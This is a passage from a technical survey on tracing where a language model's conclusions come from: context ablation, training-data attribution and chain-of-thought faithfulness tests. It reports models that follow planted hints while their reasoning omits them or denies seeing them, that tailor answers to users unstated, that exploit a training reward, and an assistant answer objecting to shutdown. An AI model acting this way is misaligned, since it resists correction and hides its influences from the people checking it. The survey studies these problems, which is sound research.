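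ContextCite gives every pattern of removals equal weight. For two passages, this produces the same equal split as the Shapley value, though on the logit scale. With more copies, the two methods give different results. If any one of ten passages is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.08. Under equal weighting, a passage makes a difference only when the other nine are all absent, which happens in one of 512 patterns, so its average effect is 0.0016.

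In practice ContextCite would probably miss the effect, since 32 random ablations have only about a 3% chance of including one that removes all ten copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and they recommend holding back some ablations to check its predictions.

### How common duplicate evidence is

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In their test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark treats as the source. For questions about financial reports, the share was about half. Claude did the annotation, and two people reviewed 60 questions from the paper's two benchmarks. Their review suggests that the true rate is higher.

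The researchers then took questions that four models had answered correctly and masked the evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model tested, still answered 94% correctly when they masked only the evidence's official location, but 53% when they masked every known copy. Across the four models, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct when only the official location was masked but not when every known copy was. A test that masks only one location would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document. Each figure comes from only 25–32 questions.

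More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers stayed the same even after all known copies were removed. It may have inferred those answers from other parts of the document, found copies that the annotation missed, or had the information from training.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that removing one copy tests whether the answer depends on that copy, and removing every copy tests whether it depends on the fact. Neither test can show which copy the model read. In the relapse case, an investigator could change the press release to "30%" and see whether the answer changes to match. This would show which source the model uses when the two conflict, but not which it used in the original run, where they agreed.

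Duplicate passages can also be mistaken for knowledge from training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts a method that removes one passage at a time. If no removal makes the answer less likely, the adapted method labels every passage as something the model already had in its weights. In the example with the abstract and the press release, it would give both this label, even though removing both lowers the probability of "40%" to 0.1.

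### When passages interact

The table also shows a limit of averaging, because A scores 0.4 whether either passage is enough or the model needs both. If the model needs both, it probably combined the two papers to get the 40% figure, but if either is enough, it may simply have copied the figure.

The LDS doesn't reveal the problem either. Across the four combinations in the table, equal scores for A and B give an LDS of 0.82 in both columns. These scores correctly predict that the probability is lowest with neither passage and highest with both, and being wrong about the cases in between doesn't lower the rank correlation much.

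For a short list of passages, an investigator can avoid this by testing every combination. Five passages have 32 combinations, the same number of ablations as in ContextCite's standard setting. The resulting probabilities show directly whether two passages duplicate each other or work together. Testing every combination is impossible with 98 sentences, but may be feasible with the few that score highest.

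A source can also influence a statement indirectly, through earlier sentences in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so removing the source of the birth year may not affect the second. Similarly, if the report has already stated both relapse counts, the model can calculate 40% from them even after both papers are removed.

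*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) deals with this in models that process images and text. It adds up influence along every path from a source to the answer, including paths through text the model generated before the answer. *Tokengeist* (2026) does something similar for conversations with agents by tracing each turn back to earlier ones. On four open-weight models, tracing turn by turn found 82–94% of the true sources, compared with 11–38% for methods that process the whole transcript in a single pass.

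### What removal does to the text

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. A score for that sentence would reflect both the loss of its content and the new error about who visits San Francisco.

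ContextCite also removes about half of the context in a typical ablation. This may leave disconnected sentences unlike anything a search would return, and the model may react to the odd text as well as to the missing information. For instance, it might answer from its training even though it would have relied on a complete article. Removing whole passages is less artificial, because a search could easily have returned four passages instead of five, but it can't show which sentence in a passage mattered.

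Besides deleting a passage, an investigator can replace it with a placeholder or, as in AT2's ablations, leave the text in place and stop the model from attending to it. Each method tests something slightly different, so a result is more convincing if it holds for more than one of them.

### Models that don't reveal probabilities

ContextCite needs the probability of a given text under each altered context. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that models available only through a company's online interface typically provide neither these probabilities nor their attention weights. The company can run the tests, but the organisation that built the research tool using its model often can't.

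An outsider can estimate the probabilities by generating many answers and counting how often the claim appears. Five passages give 32 combinations, so generating 20 answers for each requires 640 answers. Twenty answers per combination are enough to distinguish a probability of 0.9 from 0.1, but not to detect small effects. Someone also has to decide whether a paraphrase such as "reduced relapses by two fifths" counts as the same claim. Because sampling can count paraphrases, it has an advantage over measuring the probability of the exact original sentence, which can fall when removing a passage changes only the wording.

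*MaxShapley* (2025) calculates Shapley values from a language model's ratings of how well each source supports the key points of the answer, so it doesn't need probabilities. It processes less than 6% of the text that a full calculation with an LLM judge would, and its results agree closely with human annotations. It could be a reasonable way to divide payments among publishers, the kind of use it was built for. But the scores measure support rather than influence, so they can't show where the model got the 40% figure.

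## Conclusions drawn from the model's training rather than its sources

When removing passages from the context shows that a conclusion doesn't depend on them, the conclusion most likely came from the model's training. Training can also supply a conclusion when passages in the context match it. A language model computes each token from both its weights and its context, and the output doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose newspapers had widely reported the relapse result before the developers trained the model. The model might then give "40%" a high probability before the search returned anything, and the two papers might raise that probability only slightly.

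Agents sometimes answer without opening any source. In one experiment from *The Library Theorem* (2026), an agent had to find answers by following an index to the right page. When the store held 200 items of encyclopedia text, the agent opened no page in most runs and was right only 27% of the time. When the content was numbers it could not have learned in training, the same design reached 100% accuracy. An investigator can tell from the trace that no page was opened, but if the page was in the context, they have to run tests to find out whether the agent used it.

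### Asking the question without sources

The simplest test is to ask the same model the same question without documents or a search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with search agents. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools, and search added 49.4 points.

*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) includes a similar test with 3,869 questions. Without retrieval, DeepSeek gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% of them and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%. The researchers took Qwen3-32B's lower score as confirmation that its correct answers depend on retrieved evidence, so they chose it to write the answers in their search experiments. That conclusion is too strong, since the model answered almost one in five questions correctly without retrieval.

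If the model answers correctly without the sources, it could have produced the answer from training, but it may still have used the sources when it had them. The answer could also be a lucky guess, which an investigator can check by asking the same question about an invented drug. If the model answers "40%" just as often, that is probably its usual guess for questions of this kind.

The investigator should also ask the model more than once. Even if the figure appears in none of 20 answers, the model could still produce it as often as 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. A passage may also prompt the model to recall something that the question alone doesn't.

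### Contradicting what the model learned

Another test gives the model a source that contradicts its training. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified each model's beliefs by asking each question in several wordings. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternative. They then supplied passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one attributes them to a dance party.

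In one study, researchers tested five small open models and GPT-5.2 with multiple-choice questions. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with passages that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with passages that contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% with passages that contradicted it plausibly. When they told it to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. An investigator checking whether a conclusion came from training therefore has to remove the sources, because telling the model to ignore them doesn't work reliably. Similarly, a research tool's instruction to "answer only from the sources" is weak evidence that an answer came from them.

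An investigator learns more from changing the count of 24 relapses to 30, which makes the correct reduction 25%, if they also check what the model answers without sources.

| Answer without sources | Answer with the altered count | Likely origin of the original "40%" |
|---|---|---|
| No figure, or a different one | 25% | A calculation from the papers |
| 40% | 25% | Training or the papers |
| 40% | 40% | Training, or another passage with the figure |
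| No figure, or a different one | 40% | Another passage with the figure, or something that the passages prompted the model to recall |

The result in the second row is the hardest to interpret, and it may be common for well-known facts. In the original run, the papers and the model's training supported the same conclusion, so either could have been enough to produce it.

### How far a conflict test generalises

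Small changes to a prompt can reverse the result of a conflict test. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. But rewording the question alone changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B (the paper's abstract gives 80). Replacing the one-line statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely in every model.

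Differences in how researchers altered the passages may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about how often models rely on their training over a source. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time when one name in a passage was swapped. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed fluent contradictory passages 96% of the time. Rerunning the original prompt with only the fact in question changed is a better way to explain a particular conclusion.

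Training can also influence an answer without supplying it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions for each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then made ten versions of each text with invented names, dates and numbers, keeping the reasoning the same. All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, so its error rate rose by 78%.

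Of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions on the invented versions, only 1.0–3.2% matched the real-world answer. Familiarity evidently helps models reason about a text even when they don't copy a memorised answer. A model that had learned about the relapse trial might therefore calculate the 40% from the papers more reliably than it would for an unknown drug. The invented versions removed most of the cues for recall, so the low rate of copying is weaker evidence about a text that keeps the real names and changes one number. In a further test, accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced about half of the names and numbers.

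Combining knowledge from training with new facts in the context is harder still. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that models often used only their knowledge from training when a question required both.

### The influence of one training document

If a conclusion came from training, training-data attribution tries to identify the documents responsible. The most direct method is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the outputs, but repeating this for billions of documents is impractical. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining.

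Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training document z for a model with weights θ. The loss is low when the model gives the document's text a high probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all N documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one document z a small extra weight ε. The new best weights, θ(ε), minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). At a minimum the slope is zero, so:

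∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, shows how the best weights move:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. It describes how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. Let ℓ(θ) = −ln P(output | prompt) be the loss on the output that needs explaining. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate:

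dℓ/dε = −∇ℓ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A negative value means that giving the document more weight makes the output more likely. Researchers often reverse the sign so that a high score means a helpful document. Adding one more copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N.

A toy model has a single weight θ, its estimate of the percentage by which a treatment reduces relapses. It learns from four documents that report 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with the loss ½(θ − z)², where z is the reported figure. Training settles on the average, 25, and the Hessian H is 1. For the document that reports 40%, the gradient is 25 − 40 = −15, so dθ/dε is 15. Adding a second copy of that document corresponds to ε = 1/4 and should raise the estimate by 3.75, but retraining on all five documents gives 28, a rise of only 3. With 1,000 documents and the same average, the predicted and actual rises would differ by 0.1%.

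### Scaling influence functions to language models

A model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. Developers usually stop training earlier, and many sets of weights may fit the data equally well.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the technique to language models of this size. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that always has an inverse. They then approximated that matrix with EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two much smaller matrices. The resulting score estimates how the output would change if the model learned the extra document while keeping its weights and other outputs close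 to their current values. The researchers checked their scores against this narrower target because retraining would have taken too much computation, but they did not test how well the target matches real training.

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. An influence score of 1 means one more copy of a training sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight answers they plotted, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence. They concluded that the models had learned these answers from many sequences together.

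The most influential training sequences also depended on the model's size. In one answer, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. For the largest, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind a computer named Hal. It shared few words with the answer.

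Surprisingly, training sequences had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A document containing "a 40% fall in relapses followed the treatment" might therefore have little influence on a sentence that mentions the treatment first.

### Checking the scores against retraining

Later researchers have tested attribution methods by retraining smaller models. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test with planted false facts, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". The researchers removed the ten highest-scoring training examples for each altered name, retrained the model and counted how often it still gave the false answer. Removing the examples picked by attribution methods reduced false answers more than removing those picked by simpler baselines.

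The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which ContextCite's developers adapted for passages in a context. In its original form, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of its training data and check how well an attribution method predicts the outputs. One difficulty is that two models trained on the same subset can give different outputs, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how this noise lowers the measured correlation:

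measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of retrainings per subset, and λ is the variance due to randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of data. The median λ was 0.39 for GPT-2 and 3.43 for a small image classifier. With one retraining per subset, even a perfect method would score only 0.85 on GPT-2 and 0.48 on the classifier. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from two retrainings per subset and correct for it. They reproduce the standard five-retraining score with between a fifth and a half of the retrainings, but retraining a frontier model would still cost far too much.

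Conventional attribution predicts what an average model would do without a document, but explaining a single conclusion requires knowing what the model that wrote the report would have done. *MAGIC* (2025) keeps the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, and computes the exact derivative by working backwards through the training run. Its predictions are nearly exact by standard measures. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation for an output can predict the effect of removing any set of training documents. The calculation requires access to the training run, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the results are valid only for some ways of training.

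### When many documents state the same fact

A well-known trial result may appear in thousands of training documents. Removing one of them would then change almost nothing, for the same reason that removing one of two duplicate passages from a context has no effect.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues measured how repetition affects attribution. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. In one task, each fact was a function that always returns the same value. With one document per fact, a method from *TRAK* (2023) found about 90% of the right documents, and with 50 per fact it found fewer than 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, which only compares words, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

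The researchers traced much of the problem to the standard training loss. If the model gives a token the probability p, the token's gradient includes the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99, this factor makes the gradient a hundred times smaller. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore add almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its strongest tokens alone. The share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

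*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tested attribution on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that some documents influenced the model's predictions about a fact without stating it. BM25 was better than the gradient-based methods at finding documents that did state the fact. A list of documents that contain "40%" is therefore an incomplete account of how the model learned the figure, and some documents on the list may have had no effect.

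### Matching an output with the training text

Some developers search the training data for the words of the output instead of estimating influence. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a tool that does this for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
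2. Keep the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words. A response of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response as the query.

The training data for the largest OLMo model the tool covers contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool can search this data quickly because its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds.

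Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. The sentence "The treatment cut relapses by 40%" could appear word for word in an article about another drug. Even an article about the right drug may not have influenced the output if the model calculated the figure from the papers in its context.

The true origin may also have no long exact match, because the model can paraphrase what it learned or combine facts from several documents. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a match, so for passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Methods that don't need exact matches have trouble too. In *DataDignity* (2026), every method tested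 found few of the source documents when the prompts were indirect.

### Later stages of training

Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then on conversations, instructions and preferred answers. This later training can change which facts a model states without teaching it new ones. In the experiment with false capitals, instruction-trained Ministral-3 models gave the memorised capital 41 points more often than the versions without later training, while later training of Qwen3 reduced the rate by 10 points. Most of these models could already name the capitals correctly, so the later training probably changed how they used their knowledge.

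An attribution method that covers only the first training stage would miss this. Grosse and colleagues studied models before any later training, and they note that their results show how a response became available to the model, not why the finished assistant gave it. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends influence functions to models with a second training stage, but its test of EK-FAC's accuracy used a model with about 1.6 million weights, trained in a single stage.

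Open-ended text is even harder to check, because no one knows which documents the right answer should include. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) ran a check by removing the highest-scoring documents and retraining a small model from scratch, but limited resources restricted this to four outputs.

### What an outsider can establish about a closed model

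An outsider without the weights and training data can't compute influence scores or search for matches, but can still compare the model's answers when it is given no sources, the original sources and altered sources. This requires access to the same version of the model, with any built-in search turned off. Replacing the drug's name with an invented one, in both the question and the papers, can also show whether the model's familiarity with the drug affects the answer.

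These tests can't identify which documents the model learned the figure from. Finding the sentence on an old web page shows that the model could have learned it there, but not that the page was in the training data.

Someone could test the dispute over the enzyme discovery by asking the version of Claude that the agents used, without giving it tools, about details that appear in Mestre's unpublished drafts and can't be inferred from the public DNA data. If Claude repeatedly gave several unusual details correctly, that would be strong evidence against Anthropic's statement that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts. If Claude gave none, the drafts could still have been in its training data, because models can't recall everything they were trained on.

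## Written reasoning and internal computation as explanations

Changing a model's sources can show which ones an answer depends on, but not how the model used them. A chain of thought may describe that use. In the relapse case, the model might write "20% of untreated patients relapsed and 12% of treated patients, so the reduction is 40%". This explanation is only a declared link between the papers and the claim until someone tests it, even though it looks like a full account of the figure.

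### How reasoning text can be used and still mislead

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Writing out intermediate results gives it more steps of computation and adds those results to its context, where the model can use them when producing later tokens. If an investigator changes a written "12%" to "15%" and the model then continues with "25%" instead of its original result, the written figure was clearly part of that calculation.

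Other text in the context can also affect the calculation. A press release containing "40%" might make the model more likely to choose a calculation that ends at 40%, even if the model never mentions the press release. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which does little to train the models to list every influence.

Some answers hardly depend on the reasoning text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

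### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading cues to prompts, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, and their reasoning justified the new answers on other grounds. Later versions of the test usually have four steps:

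1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different, wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

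These rates don't carry over to other models, or even to other versions of the test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, with the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, which could explain the difference, as could a change in the hosted model or a judge that accepted more answers as acknowledgements.

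The result also depends on the judge, as it does with citations. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any reasoning with certain keywords as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to three other models. The table gives the share of cases each method counted as acknowledged. It leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position and rarely changed an answer.

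| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

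The professor hint shows why the methods disagree. A model may write that a professor favours option B, say that it will solve the problem itself, and then arrive at B. The keyword method accepts this reasoning because it contains the word "professor". But the reasoning implies that the model set the hint aside, when the hint changed its answer.

Young also searched for the keywords in the reasoning and the final answers separately. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who sees only the answer will therefore usually miss the hint's influence. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

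### Hints that are correct

Most hint experiments use wrong answers, but the sources a research tool finds are often right. The few results on correct hints are discouraging. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on medical questions. Wrong hints lowered Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy from 89% to 20%, and it acknowledged the hint in 51 of 100 cases. It followed the hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it acknowledged the hint. Correct hints raised its accuracy from 89% to 100%, changing only about 11 of the 100 answers, and it acknowledged none of these hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 85% of the wrong hints and acknowledged no hints of either kind.

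A wrong hint may be easier to notice than a correct one because it conflicts with the rest of the model's reasoning. If so, reasoning text is least likely to mention a source that agrees with what the model would have concluded anyway, as might happen with a well-known trial.

Asking the model directly doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" after using a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for signs of the same problem on standard test questions without planted hints, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each with different reasoning. Models trained to reason did better than others but still produced such cases.

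### Information that arrives through a tool

In a hint experiment, the hint is usually part of the user's message. A research tool gets most of its information from searches and other tools, and reasoning text appears to be less informative about these sources. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained a sign of the user's views, such as being liberal or conservative. This was either a plain summary of the views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

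Gema and colleagues looked for a statement in the reasoning that the model was tailoring its answer to the user, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the cue. They report three rates:

- The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of answers that agree with the user's preference.
- The verbalized commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those agreeing answers whose reasoning states the decision to tailor.
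- The unverbalized adoption rate (UAR) is the share of all answers that agree with the preference without such a statement, so UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

If 50 of 100 answers agree with the preference, and 20 of those 50 answers have reasoning that states the decision, the CFR is 0.5, the VCR is 0.4 and the UAR is 0.3.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The UAR was also higher for tool results on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Models stated the decision less often when given raw material than when given a summary, even when they rated the two about equally clear.

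Some of the agreement may be coincidence. Every scenario had cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would agree with half of them. Agreement rates across the models were 43–58%. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but this can't eliminate it. If cues from tools had less influence than cues in user messages, more of the agreement with tool cues would be accidental, and in those cases the model would have made no decision to follow the cue that its reasoning could include. The gap between tools and user messages may therefore partly reflect a difference in influence. The experiment also supplied a prewritten tool call, so the models were reacting to a search they hadn't chosen.

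Gema and colleagues tried to solve the problem by telling models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in UAR between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring became more common for user messages. GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models improved on tool results, so the instruction may help with some models, but a developer would have to test it on the model in use.

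Reading the reasoning also did little to help another model detect tailoring. GPT-5.6-Luna scored transcripts for signs of tailoring, first without the reasoning and then with it. With the reasoning, it ranked a transcript with tailoring above one without in 71–73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the reasoning raised this figure by one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the cue came from a tool.

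### Do an agent's reasoning, searches and answers match?

A search agent alternates between reasoning, searching and reading results before it answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) check whether a search follows from the reasoning just before it, whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results, and whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. An LLM judge does the first two checks, and software does the third by matching words.

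The table gives the share of links that passed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents to answer. Search-R1 and ReSearch were among the agents in the planting tests on citations. DeSA is another agent trained with rewards for correct answers.

| Agent | Reasoning to search | Results to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
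| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA-7B | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

DeSA-7B's searches didn't match its reasoning well, although Zhou and colleagues state that all the agents' searches did. The second link is weak for every agent. The version of Search-R1 with a reward for format often began its next search without discussing the results of the last one. It kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. It was still slightly more accurate than the ordinary version, so correct answers don't show that an agent's written reasoning is sound.

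VERITAS, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds rewards for the second and third links:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × (results to reasoning) + 0.02 × (reasoning to answer)

Averaged over seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning that used the results properly rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, and the share of answers that appeared in the reasoning rose from 80.8% to 87.0%. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. The same model gave the reward for using results and measured the improvement, so part of the first gain may come from the agent learning what that model scores highly. When the researchers applied this reward from the start of training, the agent scored higher on it but gave fewer correct answers. They interpret this as the agent exploiting the reward.

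All three checks compare one piece of text with another, so they can't establish what influenced the answer. An investigator can use a failed check to locate a flaw in the written account, but an agent could pass all three with an answer that actually came from its training.

### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute the claim that reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. They argue that a short text can't include everything that affects a large network's output. An explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately.

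Researchers took reasoning texts that had failed the hint test and put them through other tests. One test replaces the whole text with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the texts, and for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint, it changed for 60%. Those texts contributed to the answers even though they didn't mention the hint. Most of the tests used models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

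Zaman and Srivastava also generated many reasoning texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If n texts lead to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the estimate for that question is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, the average was close to 0.9 with 16 texts. For the other two models it stayed below 0.5, and for two other kinds of hint it hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava see the increase as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

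This measure makes single texts look more complete than they are. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 texts have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, but about seven out of eight texts leave it out. Someone explaining a past conclusion has only the one text from the original run. Additional texts can suggest influences to test, but they don't make the original more complete.

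Their distinction is still useful because it separates two things a reader may want from reasoning text. Reasoning that omits a press release may show quite accurately how the model calculated 40%, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the press release influenced that figure.

A hint can also influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 examples of such reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model, each for a different question. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model varying numbers of sentences from the start of the reasoning, and had it finish the rest 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more sentences, usually with a gradual increase.

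Any reasoning that heads towards a particular answer would tend to have this effect, with or without a hint, so the rise alone doesn't show what the hint contributed. More direct evidence is that the word "Wait", which often marks where a model goes back to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the prompt had a hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that a hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to check a step. In the relapse case, a press release might change nothing in the calculation and only make the model less likely to check whether the two groups of patients were comparable.

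### Finding the steps that mattered

An investigator with the full reasoning text can test its individual sentences. Deleting a sentence or rewriting it by hand is easy, but the result may be text that the model would never have written. The method in Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), *Thought Anchors*, has the model write the alternatives itself. For a sentence S, it works as follows:

1. Keep the reasoning before S and have the model continue from there 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence in place of S and runs to a final answer.
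2. Keep the reasoning up to and including S, and again have the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as S.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

importance(S) = Σ p(a without S) × ln( p(a without S) / p(a with S) )

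The sum runs over all final answers a. A score of zero means S did not change how often the model gave each answer.

Suppose S is "I should divide the difference by the untreated rate". With S, 90 of 100 continuations end in "40%", and the other 10 end in "8%" because the model only subtracts 12 from 20. Without S, the model writes an equivalent sentence in 40 of 100 continuations and something else in the other 60.

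| Continuations | "40%" | "8%" | Importance of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| With S | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | |
| Without S, all | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.31 |
| Without S, equivalents discarded | 24 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 0.75 |

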